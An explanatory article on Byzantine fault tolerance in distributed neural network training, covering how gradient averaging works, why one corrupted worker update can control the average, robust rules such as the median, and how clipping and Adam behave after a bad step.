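# Why one corrupted update can derail gradient training, and what Byzantine fault tolerance offers

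## Background: how many machines produce one training step

Byzantine fault tolerance is the ability of a group of computers to keep producing correct results while some of them behave arbitrarily, because of a defect or because an attacker controls them. Computer scientists worked out the theory from the late 1970s onwards, and engineers have since built it into aircraft and spacecraft controls. In the 2010s, machine learning researchers adopted its vocabulary to describe a problem in training large neural networks. Thousands of processors contribute to every adjustment of such a network, and the usual procedure averages whatever they send, whether or not it is correct.

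### One step of gradient descent

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. We write x for the list of parameters and d for its length, which is about 128 million for the early language model GPT-2 and 175 billion for its successor GPT-3. Training searches for values of x that reduce the average loss over all the training examples. The loss on one example is a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the right answer. For a language model, the loss is large when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next.

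The gradient of the loss is a vector with d entries, one for each parameter. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly, so a small enough move in the opposite direction lowers the loss. The learning rate, γ, is a small positive number that sets how far to move. With g for the gradient, one step is:

x ← x − γ · g

For example, a model with a single parameter, x, might predict an output by multiplying its input by x. If the input is 2 and the correct output is 6, the squared-error loss is (2x − 6)². At x = 1 the loss is 16 and the gradient is −16, so increasing x slightly lowers the loss. With γ = 0.05, the step adds 0.8 to x, and the loss on this example drops to 5.76.

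The training set of a large language model may hold trillions of tokens (word fragments), and computing the gradient over all of them at every step would be far too slow. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which goes back to a 1951 paper by Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro, instead uses the gradient on a random sample, which is a noisy estimate that is right on average. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) illustrates the advantage with a training set made of ten copies of a smaller one. The gradient over the full set takes ten times as much computation as the gradient over one copy but is identical, whereas SGD does the same amount of computation in both cases. Real data do not repeat exactly, but they contain a good deal of near-repetition.

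In its simplest form, SGD samples one example per step, but large training runs use a batch of many. *The Life of a Token* (2026), a tutorial on the network traffic of training, puts the usual batch for a language model at roughly one to ten million tokens; GPT-3's was 3.2 million. Some runs use far more. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model trained on about 64 million tokens per step at first and about 75 million later. Optimisers commonly used for large models, such as Adam, also transform the gradient before applying it, but the plain rule above is enough to show the machines' role.

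### Sharing the step among workers

On one GPU, the type of processor that does most of this arithmetic, a model of 1.3 billion parameters would need more than three years to get through a trillion tokens, by the rough estimate in *The Life of a Token*. Data-parallel training divides the work. Each of n workers holds the same parameters x, and worker i computes a gradient, gᵢ, on its own share of the batch. Sergeev and Del Balso (2018), in *Horovod*, the description of a software library from Uber, set out the loop: every copy of the program reads its chunk of data and computes a gradient, the copies average their gradients, each copy changes its model by the result, and the loop begins again. In symbols:

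x ← x − γ · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

Splitting the batch changes the result only by rounding error. The loss on a batch is an average over its examples, and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) checks this identity in code with four shares. The shares must be of equal size, or the average must weight them by size. Suppose the first worker in the one-parameter model has the example above, with gradient −16 at x = 1, and two others have examples with gradients −4 and −10. The average is −10, and all three workers move x from 1 to 1.5. Because they start from the same x and apply the same step, their copies stay identical.

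*The Life of a Token* works through a realistic example, training GPT-2 on eight GPUs with a batch of 524,288 tokens. Each GPU handles 65,536 tokens, which don't all fit in its memory at once, so it processes them in two lots and adds up the gradients. The GPUs communicate only after they have done this. Each contributes a vector with one entry per model parameter, which takes up about 256 megabytes at two bytes per entry.

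A worker can be a group of GPUs. When a model is too large for one GPU, engineers split each copy across several, either by dividing the arithmetic inside each layer (tensor parallelism) or by giving each GPU a set of consecutive layers (pipeline parallelism). *Towards Scalable Customization and Deployment of Multi-Agent Systems for Enterprise Applications* (2026) reports a run on 2,048 GPUs in which each group of eight shared one copy, so there were 256 workers to average over. A wrong number on any GPU enters the average as part of its group's single vector.

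### A server or an all-reduce

In the older method of combining gradients, the workers send them to a server, a separate machine that averages them, applies the step and sends back the new parameters. Much of the theory of faulty workers assumes this layout. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) assumes that the server is reliable and divides training into synchronous rounds. In each round, the server broadcasts the parameters x, each worker returns its estimate of the gradient, and the server combines the estimates.

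A single server easily becomes a communication bottleneck, and with several servers, every worker has to exchange data with each of them. Sergeev and Del Balso lost about half of their computing resources to communication when they trained on 128 GPUs with the server-based method then standard in TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software.

An all-reduce doesn't need the server. It is any procedure that gives every machine in a group the sum, or the average, of all their vectors. In the simplest version, each worker sends its whole vector to all the others, and each adds up the vectors itself. Each of the eight GPUs above would then send 7 × 256 megabytes, or nearly 1.8 gigabytes, at every step.

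In the ring version, each worker sends much less data. The workers form a circle, and each cuts its vector into n chunks. With three workers, worker 1 sends its first chunk to worker 2, which adds its own first chunk and sends the sum to worker 3. Worker 3 adds its own first chunk and then holds the finished total for that part of the vector. The other chunks travel the same way at the same time, starting from different workers. After n − 1 exchanges, each worker holds one finished chunk, and another n − 1 exchanges carry the finished chunks to every worker. Each of the eight GPUs sends 448 megabytes, and the amount stays below twice the size of the vector however many workers join. For smaller vectors, engineers often prefer a tree, in which partial sums move from the leaves to the root.

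All-reduce became the mainstream method as dense clusters of identical GPUs with fast links spread, according to *Revisiting Parameter Server in LLM Post-Training* (Wan, Qi and colleagues, 2026). *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) describes a communication library that Meta engineers have since built for clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs. Wan and colleagues adapt the parameter server to current systems, many of which store only a slice of the parameters on each device. In their scheme, every device acts as the server for its own slice while it works on its own share of the data. This ran up to 36% faster than the standard scheme on texts of very uneven length.

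The choice between a server and a ring doesn't change the arithmetic of an ordinary step, but it matters when looking for a bad vector. A server receives all n vectors separately and can compare them. In a ring, a worker receives one raw chunk from its neighbour in the first exchange and only sums after that, so no machine ever has all n vectors to compare.

### What "a corrupted update" can mean

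Errors can enter this process at three levels, and people could reasonably call any of them a corrupted update.

The smallest unit that can be corrupted is one training example, such as a mislabeled picture or a misleading web page that someone planted. A worker computes the gradient on that example correctly and includes it in the batch average. Early in the A.X K1 run, a batch held 16,384 sequences of text, so one sequence accounted for only 1/16,384 of the average. The person who planted the text also can't set its gradient directly, because they control only the text.

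A worker's whole vector, gᵢ, has a larger weight, 1/n, and a faulty or hostile worker can set all d entries directly, without computing them from data.

The error can also occur after the averaging. If the server miscalculates the average, or a memory fault corrupts a finished chunk before a worker sends it around the ring, every worker applies the same wrong change. By then, no other vectors remain to dilute the error or to compare it with.

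From here on, an update is the vector one worker contributes, and the step is the combined change to the parameters. Unless otherwise noted, a corrupted update is one worker's bad vector, averaged with the others.

### Crashes, silent errors and Byzantine faults

In *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach*, Schneider (1990) counts a component as faulty once its behaviour no longer matches its specification. A worker's specification is to compute the gradient at the current x on its assigned data and send it. Researchers classify faults by what the machine does, regardless of the cause.

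The mildest failure is for a machine to stop. Lecture notes from UNSW, an Australian university, define a crash failure as one in which a machine works correctly until it halts, and a "fail-stop" failure as a crash that the other machines can detect. When a worker's update is missing because it crashed, the server in Blanchard and colleagues' model substitutes a vector of zeros, which slightly shortens the step if the updates are averaged. But an all-reduce cannot finish without the missing worker, so the run stops until it can restart from a saved copy. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) lists 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 GPUs, including five faults in the links between GPUs and two GPUs that dropped out. Other machines in the cluster kept running but slowed down, and because the workers synchronise at every step, one slow machine can delay the whole run. Crashes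 and delays waste time and money, but they don't put wrong numbers into x.

A worker can corrupt a training step without triggering an alarm if it replies on time with a vector of the right length but some wrong entries. Such accidental errors may come from a software bug, or from a chip that miscalculates without raising an error signal, which engineers call silent data corruption.

A Byzantine fault, named after a 1982 allegory about treacherous generals, can involve any kind of misbehaviour. A Byzantine worker may send any vector, or none, and may change its behaviour from one step to the next. If it communicates with several machines, it may send them conflicting messages, which is called equivocation. Byzantine workers may also coordinate. Blanchard and colleagues assume that these workers have full knowledge of the system, including the server's formula and the vectors that the other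 workers propose.

Byzantine failure is the worst case because a Byzantine worker can do anything, including crash, lag or miscalculate. A guarantee that holds against a given number of Byzantine workers therefore also holds against any mixture of the same number of crashed, miscalculating and hostile ones. Schneider describes the Byzantine model as the weakest possible assumption about the effects of a failure, since it rules nothing out. *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning* (2019) adds a security reason to adopt it, which is that an attacker may take over a machine without anybody noticing. However, designers must then provide for behaviour that may never occur. Schneider thought it prudent for life-critical systems to tolerate Byzantine failures, but considered the fail-stop assumption sufficient for most applications.

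The word "Byzantine" does not imply malice. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) lists software bugs, network delays and biased local data as causes alongside attackers. Biased data fits that list least well, because a worker that computes correctly on unusual data is still following its specification.

An honest worker is one that follows the prescribed procedure correctly, so a worker with a failing chip is not honest in this sense, even if its owner means no harm. At most f of the n workers are Byzantine, and nobody knows in advance which ones. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) models an honest worker's update as the true gradient plus random noise with an average of zero. The noise usually comes from the choice of examples. Two honest workers with different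 examples will hardly ever send the same vector, so a difference between updates does not by itself show that anything is wrong.

The number f is an assumption. Schneider preferred to state fault tolerance as a maximum number of faulty components rather than an average time between failures, because the maximum makes explicit what has to hold for the system to work. If more than f components fail, the system may still run correctly, but this is no longer guaranteed. Engineers can use reliability statistics to choose f for hardware faults, but they have no such statistics for an attacker's plans and have to rely on judgement.

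What remains is the formula that combines the updates, the aggregation rule. It is a function F that turns n vectors into one, and with it the step becomes:

x ← x − γ · F(g₁, g₂, …, gₙ)

In ordinary training F is the average, and a single Byzantine worker is enough to control it.

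## Why one arbitrary vector controls an average

In an average over hundreds of workers, each update has a small weight, so the good updates outweigh a bad one of ordinary size. But a Byzantine worker can send arbitrarily large numbers, and a large enough number is still large after being multiplied by a small weight. Blanchard and colleagues formalized this observation in a short lemma about every aggregation rule that adds up the updates with fixed weights.

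### The lemma and its proof

Let the rule be a weighted sum,

F(g₁, …, gₙ) = λ₁g₁ + λ₂g₂ + … + λₙgₙ

where the weights λᵢ are fixed numbers and none of them is zero. In the ordinary average, every weight is 1/n. Let u be any vector with d entries. The lemma is that a single Byzantine worker can make the output of F equal u.

To prove it, number the workers so that the Byzantine one comes last, and let it send

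gₙ = (u − λ₁g₁ − … − λₙ₋₁gₙ₋₁) / λₙ

The server multiplies this vector by λₙ, which undoes the division, and adds the other workers' terms, which cancel the subtractions, leaving only u. For the average, the formula becomes gₙ = n·u − (g₁ + … + gₙ₋₁).

Suppose four honest workers are training a model with one parameter, x, and they send gradients of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. Their average is 1.05, so x should decrease. To make the average of all five gradients −1, a fifth worker must bring their sum to −5. The honest gradients add up to 4.2, so it sends −9.2. The server computes (4.2 − 9.2)/5 = −1 and increases x. In a model with d parameters, the worker repeats this arithmetic for each entry, and it can choose every entry of u separately.

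Because the server moves the parameters from x to x − γu, a worker that sets u also sets the next x. To move the parameters to some value x*, it makes u equal to (x − x*)/γ. If x is 1, γ is 0.05 and the target is 0, the average must be 20, so the fifth worker sends 95.8. Under plain SGD, one worker can therefore replace the whole model with another of the same shape in a single step.

Other researchers have used gentler targets to make the same point. In *Federated Variance-Reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent with Robustness to Byzantine Attacks* (Wu, Ling and colleagues, 2019), the Byzantine worker sends minus the sum of all the other updates, which would be −4.2 in the example. The average is then zero and x stays where it is. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018) uses the target u = −g/n, where g is the true gradient, so each step raises the loss slightly.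 No sudden jump in the parameters would reveal this attack, although the bad update is about as long as the sum of all the honest ones.

### What the worker has to know and send

To make the aggregate exactly u, the Byzantine worker needs the weighted sum of the honest updates, but not the individual vectors. Blanchard and colleagues assume the worker has access to all information, including this sum. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) makes a similar assumption, giving faulty machines access to all the training data, the programs that every machine runs, and the server's random numbers.

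That is a lot to assume, but a worker can sometimes get the sum by ordinary means. Anyone who has x and the other workers' data can recompute their gradients, though this means repeating all of their computation. In a ring all-reduce, the worker that completes a chunk receives the sum of everyone else's entries just before adding its own, so it has exactly the sum the formula requires for that chunk. A worker can also estimate the sum from the previous step. Under plain SGD, dividing the last change in x by −γ gives the last average, from which the worker can subtract its own contribution.

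An estimate of the honest workers' numbers is usually good enough, because averaging divides the error in their estimated sum by n. If the fifth worker guesses that those numbers are all about 1, it sends −9 instead of −9.2, and the average is −0.96 instead of −1.

A worker with no information about the others can still do great damage by sending a very large number. If it sends −1,000, the average in the example is −199.16, and any four honest values between 0 and 2 would give an average between −200 and −198.4. The worker can't set the exact average, but it determines the sign and rough size.

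Xie and colleagues ran a blind attack of this kind. Twenty workers trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, and the researchers replaced six of the updates with random vectors whose entries had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 200. Training with the ordinary average failed. Six corrupted workers are many more than the lemma requires, but even one such vector, after division by 20, adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 to every entry of the average.

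With more workers, the attacker has to send a larger update, but the attack is no harder. To shift the average by some amount, a worker has to shift its own update by n times that amount, so 256 times with 256 workers. A standard 32-bit number can be as large as 3.4 × 10³⁸, and it takes four bytes whatever its size. If the server limited the norm of the updates it accepts, the worker could no longer reach every u, and the lemma would not apply.

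### Changing the weights

A worker with any fixed nonzero weight can control the output, even if the server gives less weight to workers it trusts less. Suppose the server cuts the fifth worker's weight from 0.2 to 0.01 and gives each of the others 0.2475. The honest updates now contribute 1.0395 to the sum, and the fifth worker can still bring the output to −1 by sending −203.95 instead of −9.2. It finds this value by subtracting the honest contribution from the output it wants and dividing by its own weight.

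A weight of zero excludes a worker, but as Blanchard and colleagues note, the server must first identify the Byzantine worker. If it drops the fifth worker, it gets the correct average, 1.05. If it drops the first by mistake, the average of the remaining four is −1.475, which is worse than before because the bad update now has a weight of a quarter instead of a fifth.

Averaging a random selection of the updates at each step does not help either. Chen and colleagues reject this idea because their attacker knows the server's random numbers and therefore knows which updates will count. That is a very strong assumption, but the idea fails even if the selection stays secret. A server that picks three of five updates at random includes any given worker's update in 60% of the steps. The chance of excluding that worker for ten steps in a row is about one in 10,000, and a worker that sends an enormous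 vector every time needs to be included only once.

The lemma does not cover rules whose weights depend on the updates, such as the median and Krum, a rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed in the same work. The median of five numbers gives all the weight to the middle one, and which number that is depends on what the workers send. A Byzantine worker that sends −9.2 therefore gets a weight of zero, even though no one has identified it as Byzantine.

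### The breakdown point

Statisticians had known about this weakness of the average for decades. Frank Hampel introduced the term "breakdown point" in his 1968 doctoral thesis and published a slightly different version in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (1971). His definition roughly measured how far the true probability distribution could stray from the assumed one before an estimate became useless. According to *Breakdown and Groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005), David Donoho and Peter Huber introduced the simpler version for finite samples in 1982 and 1983 publications. In *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (2005), Hampel called Donoho and Huber's 1983 paper a standard reference, but he had never felt the need for a general finite-sample definition, since different problems called for different ones.

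The finite-sample breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest fraction of its input values that, when replaced with arbitrary values, can push the estimate arbitrarily far from its original value. Replacing one value is enough to do this to the mean, so the mean of n values has a breakdown point of 1/n. With 256 workers that is about 0.4%, and it approaches zero as n grows.

*The Breakdown Point* (Davies and Gather, 2007) gives the median's exact breakdown point as (n + 1)/2, rounded down to a whole number and then divided by n. With five values this is 3/5. If the fifth worker in the example sends −9.2 or minus a million, the median is 1.0. If it sends plus a million, the median is 1.1. Three Byzantine workers can put the median anywhere, but two can't move it outside the range of the three honest values, because the median is either an honest value itself or has an honest value on each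 side.

Some authors use another convention, so published figures can look inconsistent even when they describe the same behaviour. *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003), a set of lecture notes from MIT, defines the breakdown point as the largest fraction of bad values that cannot do unlimited harm. Under this definition, the mean has a breakdown point of 0 instead of 1/n, and the median of five values has a breakdown point of 2/5 instead of 3/5.

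The mean and the median differ so much because of how they treat distance. The mean minimises the sum of squared distances to the data, so each value's pull on it grows in proportion to its distance. The median minimises the sum of plain distances, so a value a million units away pulls no harder than a value one unit away. Chen and colleagues use the same property in higher dimensions with the geometric median, the point with the smallest sum of plain distances to the data.

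No reasonable rule of this type can do much better than the median. Davies and Gather illustrate the limit with six numbers: 1.3, 1.5, 1.8, and the same three with a large number λ added to each. If the low values are honest and the high ones corrupt, the answer should stay near 1.5 however large λ is, but if the high values are the honest ones, it should be near 1.5 + λ. The six numbers are the same in both cases, so no formula can give the right answer in both. The argument applies to any rule whose output shifts by λ when all its inputs shift by λ, as the mean and median do, so any such rule needs a majority of honest inputs.

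Rules without that property can have a higher breakdown point but may still be of little use. A rule that always outputs zero has a breakdown point of 1 because no corruption can change its output, but a model trained with it would never learn anything. Davies and Gather give a less extreme example, in which an ordinary least-squares estimate is confined to a fixed range. Corrupt data can't make the estimate arbitrarily large, but it can still push it to either end of the range. The breakdown point measures protection only against unlimited damage, and a Byzantine worker may achieve its goal with less.

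Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, was interested in accidental errors such as wrong decimal points, copying errors and mistaken measurements. He concluded from several reports that 5–10% of the values in a data set were usually wrong. A spot check of medical data in one clinic had found 8–12%. He thought statisticians had got by with the mean largely because they threw out stray values before averaging, and he saw a growing danger in computers processing data without a competent statistician looking at them. Neural network training is an extreme case of this, since no person reads the vectors that the software averages.

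Rejecting outliers automatically is hard when the data are vectors. Donoho and Gasko (1992), in *Breakdown Properties of Location Estimates Based on Halfspace Depth and Projected Outlyingness*, found that various methods that reject apparent outliers and average the rest have breakdown points of at most 1/(d + 1) in d dimensions. That limit is one third in two dimensions and less than 1% in 100. It doesn't apply to every rule, since taking the median of each coordinate separately has a breakdown point of about one half in any number of dimensions.

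### Errors scattered over the coordinates

Hampel remarked in 2005 that gross errors often occur partly in single coordinates. Xie and colleagues built a fault model around this possibility. They arrange the updates in a table with a row for each of the n workers and a column for each of the d parameters. In the usual Byzantine model, the bad numbers fill whole rows, but this model allows them anywhere, as long as no column has more than a given number of them. For example, an attacker who tampers with data on the network might change a few numbers in many updates.

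Each entry of the average depends on only one column, so the lemma applies to each column separately, and an attacker who controls one number in a column controls that entry of the step. An attacker who can change one number in every column therefore has the same power over the average as one who controls a worker, no matter which rows those numbers are in.

The difference matters for rules that judge each update as a whole. Xie and colleagues consider a case in which the first update is wrong in its first entry, the second update in its second entry, and so on. With three workers and a true gradient of (1, 1, 1), it could look like this:

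| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update 1 | −100 | 1 | 1 |
| Update 2 | 1 | −100 | 1 |
| Update 3 | 1 | 1 | −100 |
| Average | −32.7 | −32.7 | −32.7 |
| Median of each column | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only three of the nine numbers are wrong, but every update contains an error, so a server that tries to pick out one good update, as Krum does, cannot succeed. Whichever it chooses, the step moves one parameter far in the wrong direction, and a large enough error outweighs the progress on all the others. Xie and colleagues use this case to prove that no rule whose output is always one of its inputs can withstand scattered errors. If each update comes from a different worker, every worker counts as bad (f = n), and a guarantee that assumes only a minority of workers are corrupted no longer applies.

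They also tested it, again with 20 workers and handwritten digits. In each of the first 1,000 columns, they took one of the 20 numbers and flipped four of its 32 bits, including the sign and two of the bits that set its order of magnitude. If the bits are numbered from the least significant, this turns 0.01 into roughly −1.5 × 10¹⁷. Only two of the rules they tested withstood these errors: the median of each column and a variant that averages the values nearest to that median. Krum got stuck at bad solutions whatever value the researchers set for the expected number of Byzantine workers.

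In another test, Xie and colleagues divided the parameters among 20 servers and let an attacker interfere with one of them. Each number that reached this server had a 0.05% chance of being multiplied by −10²⁰. The same two rules still worked. With 20 workers, this rate means that about 1% of the columns on that server contain at least one bad number at every step, and one is enough to ruin an average. A column median fails only when about half of the 20 numbers in a column are bad at once, which practically never happens at this rate.

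### From one step to a whole run

The lemma concerns a single step. Blanchard and colleagues add that one Byzantine worker can prevent convergence, so that x never settles at a point where the gradient is zero. To do this, the worker must keep sending bad updates. If it forces the same non-zero u at every step, x moves in one direction forever. Proofs of convergence commonly let the learning rate shrink, but slowly enough that the learning rates sum to infinity, so x still drifts without limit.

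Chen and colleagues allow the set of faulty machines to change from round to round. For the average, this is just as bad as having one permanently faulty machine, provided that every round has at least one.

The outcome is less clear if the corruption is intermittent. A worker that makes the average zero in half of the steps only slows training to about half its normal speed. A worker that can act in one step out of 100 may still cancel the progress of the other 99, but u must then be 99 times as long as the honest average and point the opposite way. By the formula above, the worker's own update must be about 100n times as long as an honest one. This assumes that the gradient hardly changes over the 100 steps, which is unlikely after such a large jump. If the corruption happens only once, the lemma covers where x lands after that step, and ordinary SGD continues from there.

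## What happens after the bad step: recovery, clipping and bounded-step optimisers

Suppose one worker sends one enormous update, the server averages it in, and every later update is honest. The bad update moves x by a distance that depends on the optimiser. Gradient descent then continues downhill from wherever x has landed, with no record of where x was supposed to be. Whether this undoes the damage depends on the shape of the loss.

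### Recovery on a quadratic loss

Recovery is easiest to follow on a quadratic loss, (μ/2)(x − x*)², where x* is the minimum and μ is the curvature, the rate at which the gradient grows with distance from x*. The gradient is μ(x − x*), so each step with step size γ multiplies the error, x − x*, by 1 − γμ. If γμ is 0.01, every step removes 1% of the error. If a bad update leaves x a million units from the minimum, the error falls to 1 in about 1,375 steps, a small part of a run of several hundred thousand.

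A larger displacement takes only slightly longer to undo. Qiao, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *Fault Tolerance in Iterative-Convergent Machine Learning*, prove this for any method that multiplies the error by at most a constant factor r, below 1, at each step. If the remaining error is e when a displacement of length D occurs, the number of extra steps is at most

log(1 + D/e) / log(1/r)

With r = 0.99 and e = 1, recovery from a displacement of a million takes the same 1,375 steps, and recovery from a trillion takes about 2,750.

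A real model's curvature varies by direction, and the model recovers slowly along flat directions. Where γμ is 0.0001, a displacement of a million takes about 138,000 steps to shrink to 1, and where the curvature is zero it never shrinks. A falling learning rate also slows recovery. Under the textbook schedule γ = 1/(μt), an error from step 1,000 has shrunk to 1,000/t of its original size by step t, so a displacement of a million does not fall to 1 until step one billion.

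Some methods return the average of x over all steps instead of the last x, because averaging smooths out the noise of SGD. In the first example, with γμ = 0.01, the error is a million, then 990,000, then 980,100, and so on. These errors add up to 100 million, which shifts the average over a million steps by 100, even though x itself returns to within 1 of the minimum long before the end. A mean over steps is as sensitive to one extreme value as a mean over workers. Averaging only the later part of the run avoids the problem if the bad step happens early enough for x to recover before the averaging starts.

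### Other losses, and the end of a run in NaN

Recovering from a bad step is easy on the quadratic because its curvature is the same everywhere. The loss x⁴/4 also has a single minimum, at zero, but its gradient is x³, which grows much faster than the quadratic's. With γ = 0.01, x returns to the minimum from anywhere within about 14 of it. From x = 20, the next values are −60, 2,100, −93 million and 8 × 10²¹. The gradient at that last value is about 5 × 10⁶⁵, too large for a 32-bit floating-point number, so the computer stores it as infinity. One step later, the update subtracts infinity from infinity, which gives NaN ("not a number").

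NaN is permanent, because arithmetic on NaN gives NaN. Once it enters the parameters, it normally spreads through the network's outputs to the loss, and then to the gradients of every worker. More training cannot repair the model, so the engineers have to go back to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the run. A worker can also cause this directly by sending a single NaN. The simplest defence is to check the combined gradient for infinities and NaN before every step and skip the step if there are any.

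A non-convex loss, such as a neural network's, can have many minima, and after a bad step x may not return to the one it left. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) illustrates loss spikes with just two parameters and the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2. Its minima form a curved valley, w₁w₂ = 1, and the curvature across the valley is w₁² + w₂². Suppose a bad step moves x from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1). The loss is zero at both points, so later gradients don't move x back. But the curvature has risen from 2 to 100, and gradient descent is unstable wherever the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the curvature. A learning rate of 0.05, which was safe at (1, 1), is therefore too large at (10, 0.1), where even a tiny disturbance grows from step to step. Such an instability can also be temporary. In the work's own simulation, x starts on a steep part of the valley, the loss rises tenfold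 within two steps, and x then settles in a flatter part.

In real networks, the effect of a single disturbance depends heavily on when it happens. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a small image classifier on identical batches and disturbed one copy once, for example by adding a rescaled version of one extra training step. At the very start, changing a single weight was enough to make the copies reach different minima, separated by a region of higher loss. Only 0.5% of the way through training, the same disturbances had much less effect. After the halfway point, only very large disturbances, about 10% of the scale of the initial weights, separated the copies. A different minimum is not necessarily worse, and the researchers trained their networks long enough to reach similar performance.

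Those disturbances were random noise or ordinary gradients, whereas a Byzantine worker under plain SGD can move x to a point of its choosing. If the loss on the training data is low there, the honest workers' gradients are close to zero and later steps barely change the model, even if it behaves badly on inputs that the data do not cover.

### Clipping after averaging and before it

Gradient clipping limits the length of the gradient. If the norm ‖g‖ exceeds a threshold c, the software multiplies the vector by c/‖g‖, which shortens it to length c and keeps its direction. Large training runs usually clip once per step, after averaging the gradients. *K2-Horizon* (2026) used c = 1 for the largest model in its family of open language models, which has 375 billion parameters. Clipping took effect on about 1.5% of steps in the first phase of that model's training and 0.5% in the second.

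In the earlier example with five workers, the honest gradients were 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and a blind attacker sent −1,000, so the average was −199.16. Clipping the average to a magnitude of 1 changes it to −1. The parameter then moves by γ instead of about 199γ, but still in the wrong direction.

The same happens in many dimensions. Suppose 255 honest workers send identical gradients of length 0.5, and one worker sends a vector of length one million at a right angle to them. The average has an honest part of length 0.498 and a corrupt part of length 3,906. After clipping, the corrupt part has length 1 and the honest part about 0.00013. Training loses one step and x moves a distance γ off course, which is harmless if it happens once. But a worker that knows the other updates can set the average to any vector u of length at most c, because clipping leaves such a vector unchanged.

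Clipping each update before averaging limits each worker's contribution to the average to c/n, and the combined contribution of f Byzantine workers to fc/n. In the example, the five clipped values are 0.9, 1, 1, 1 and −1. Their average is 0.58, so x moves in the right direction at a little over half the speed.

Clipping each worker's gradient can distort the update even when every worker is honest. Three honest gradients of −1, −1 and 5 have an average of 1, but clipped at 1 they average −1/3, which has the wrong sign. Individual gradients are noisier than their average, so a threshold that suits the average may cut off much of what honest workers send. The protection also depends on who does the clipping. A server can clip every update on arrival, but in a ring all-reduce each worker has to clip its own vector, and a hostile worker can skip that step.

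Clipping has to be in place before a bad step, because it slows recovery from a large displacement. On a quadratic with μ = 1 and γ = 0.01, unclipped gradient descent recovers from a displacement of a million in 1,375 steps. With the gradient clipped to 1, each step moves at most 0.01, so recovery takes about 100 million steps.

### Adam after one enormous gradient

Adam, the optimiser that Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, limits its steps in another way. For each parameter it keeps a running average m of past gradients and a running average v of their squares. At every step,

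m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g  
v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²  
x ← x − γ · m/√v

The usual decay rates are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. The full method also corrects m and v for starting at zero and adds a tiny constant to the denominator, but neither matters late in training.

Suppose a parameter's gradients usually have size 1, so v is about 1, and then one averaged gradient of a million arrives without clipping. It raises m to about 0.1 × 10⁶ = 100,000 and v to about 0.001 × 10¹² = 10⁹, whose square root is about 31,623. The ratio of m to √v is about 3.16, so the parameter moves by that many learning rates, compared with a million under plain SGD. The size of the bad gradient cancels out of the ratio, so a gradient of a billion would cause the same move.

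The parameter keeps moving after the bad step, because m still contains most of the bad gradient at the next step. Each step multiplies m by 0.9 and √v by √0.999, so each move is about 0.9005 times the one before. The moves, including the first, add up to 3.16/(1 − 0.9005), or about 32 learning rates.

After that the parameter hardly moves, because the optimiser divides honest gradients of size 1 by a √v of more than 30,000, and v shrinks by only 0.1% per step. The bad gradient's contribution to v takes ln(10⁹)/0.0010005 ≈ 20,700 steps to fall to 1, the normal level. After 10,000 steps, the parameter still moves at less than 0.5% of its normal speed. Making the bad gradient ten times larger adds about 4,600 steps to the recovery.

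Many language models use β₂ = 0.95 instead, which shortens Adam's memory and changes all three results:

| Effect of one gradient a million times the usual size | β₂ = 0.999 | β₂ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| First move, in learning rates | 3.16 | 0.45 |
| Total move, in learning rates | 31.8 | 5.8 |
| Steps until its share of v is back to the normal level | 20,713 | 480 |

Kingma and Ba give 3.16 times the learning rate as the upper bound on how far one Adam step can move a parameter with the default decay rates, reached when every earlier gradient was zero. An attacker who controls many consecutive gradients can exceed this bound. If the gradients grow by 11% per step, a single step can approach 7.3 times the learning rate. *The Convergence Behavior of Adam under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) proves that, for any sequence of gradients, a step is at most √((1 − β₁)/(1 − β₂)) times the learning rate.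 This factor is 10 with the default decay rates and 1 when the two rates are equal.

The long slow period makes rare attacks effective. Suppose a worker raises the average gradient to a million once every 10,000 steps, with β₂ = 0.999. Even if all the honest gradients between two attacks point the same way, they move the parameter by only about nine learning rates in total, while each attack moves it by 32. An even larger gradient can freeze a parameter permanently. A value of 10²⁵ fits into a 32-bit floating-point number but its square does not, so v becomes infinite and stays infinite, and every later move is zero.

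Clipping the average before Adam receives it prevents most of this, but it limits the length of the whole vector rather than the size of each entry. In a model with a billion parameters, a gradient of length 1 has typical entries of about 0.00003. A corrupt gradient concentrated in one entry can pass the clipping with a value of 1, roughly 32,000 times the usual size. With β₂ = 0.999, that parameter then stalls for almost 14,000 steps.

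Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SPAM*, limit both the size of individual gradient entries and how long they affect Adam. In training runs with no attacker, on models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters, they found gradients up to 1,000 times the typical size. Setting these to zero improved a 60-million-parameter model, so the spikes were harmful. Their optimiser limits each entry to about 71 times the square root of its v. It also resets m and v to zero every 500 steps, then raises the learning rate gradually over 150 steps. A bad gradient can therefore slow a parameter for at most 500 steps instead of 20,700.

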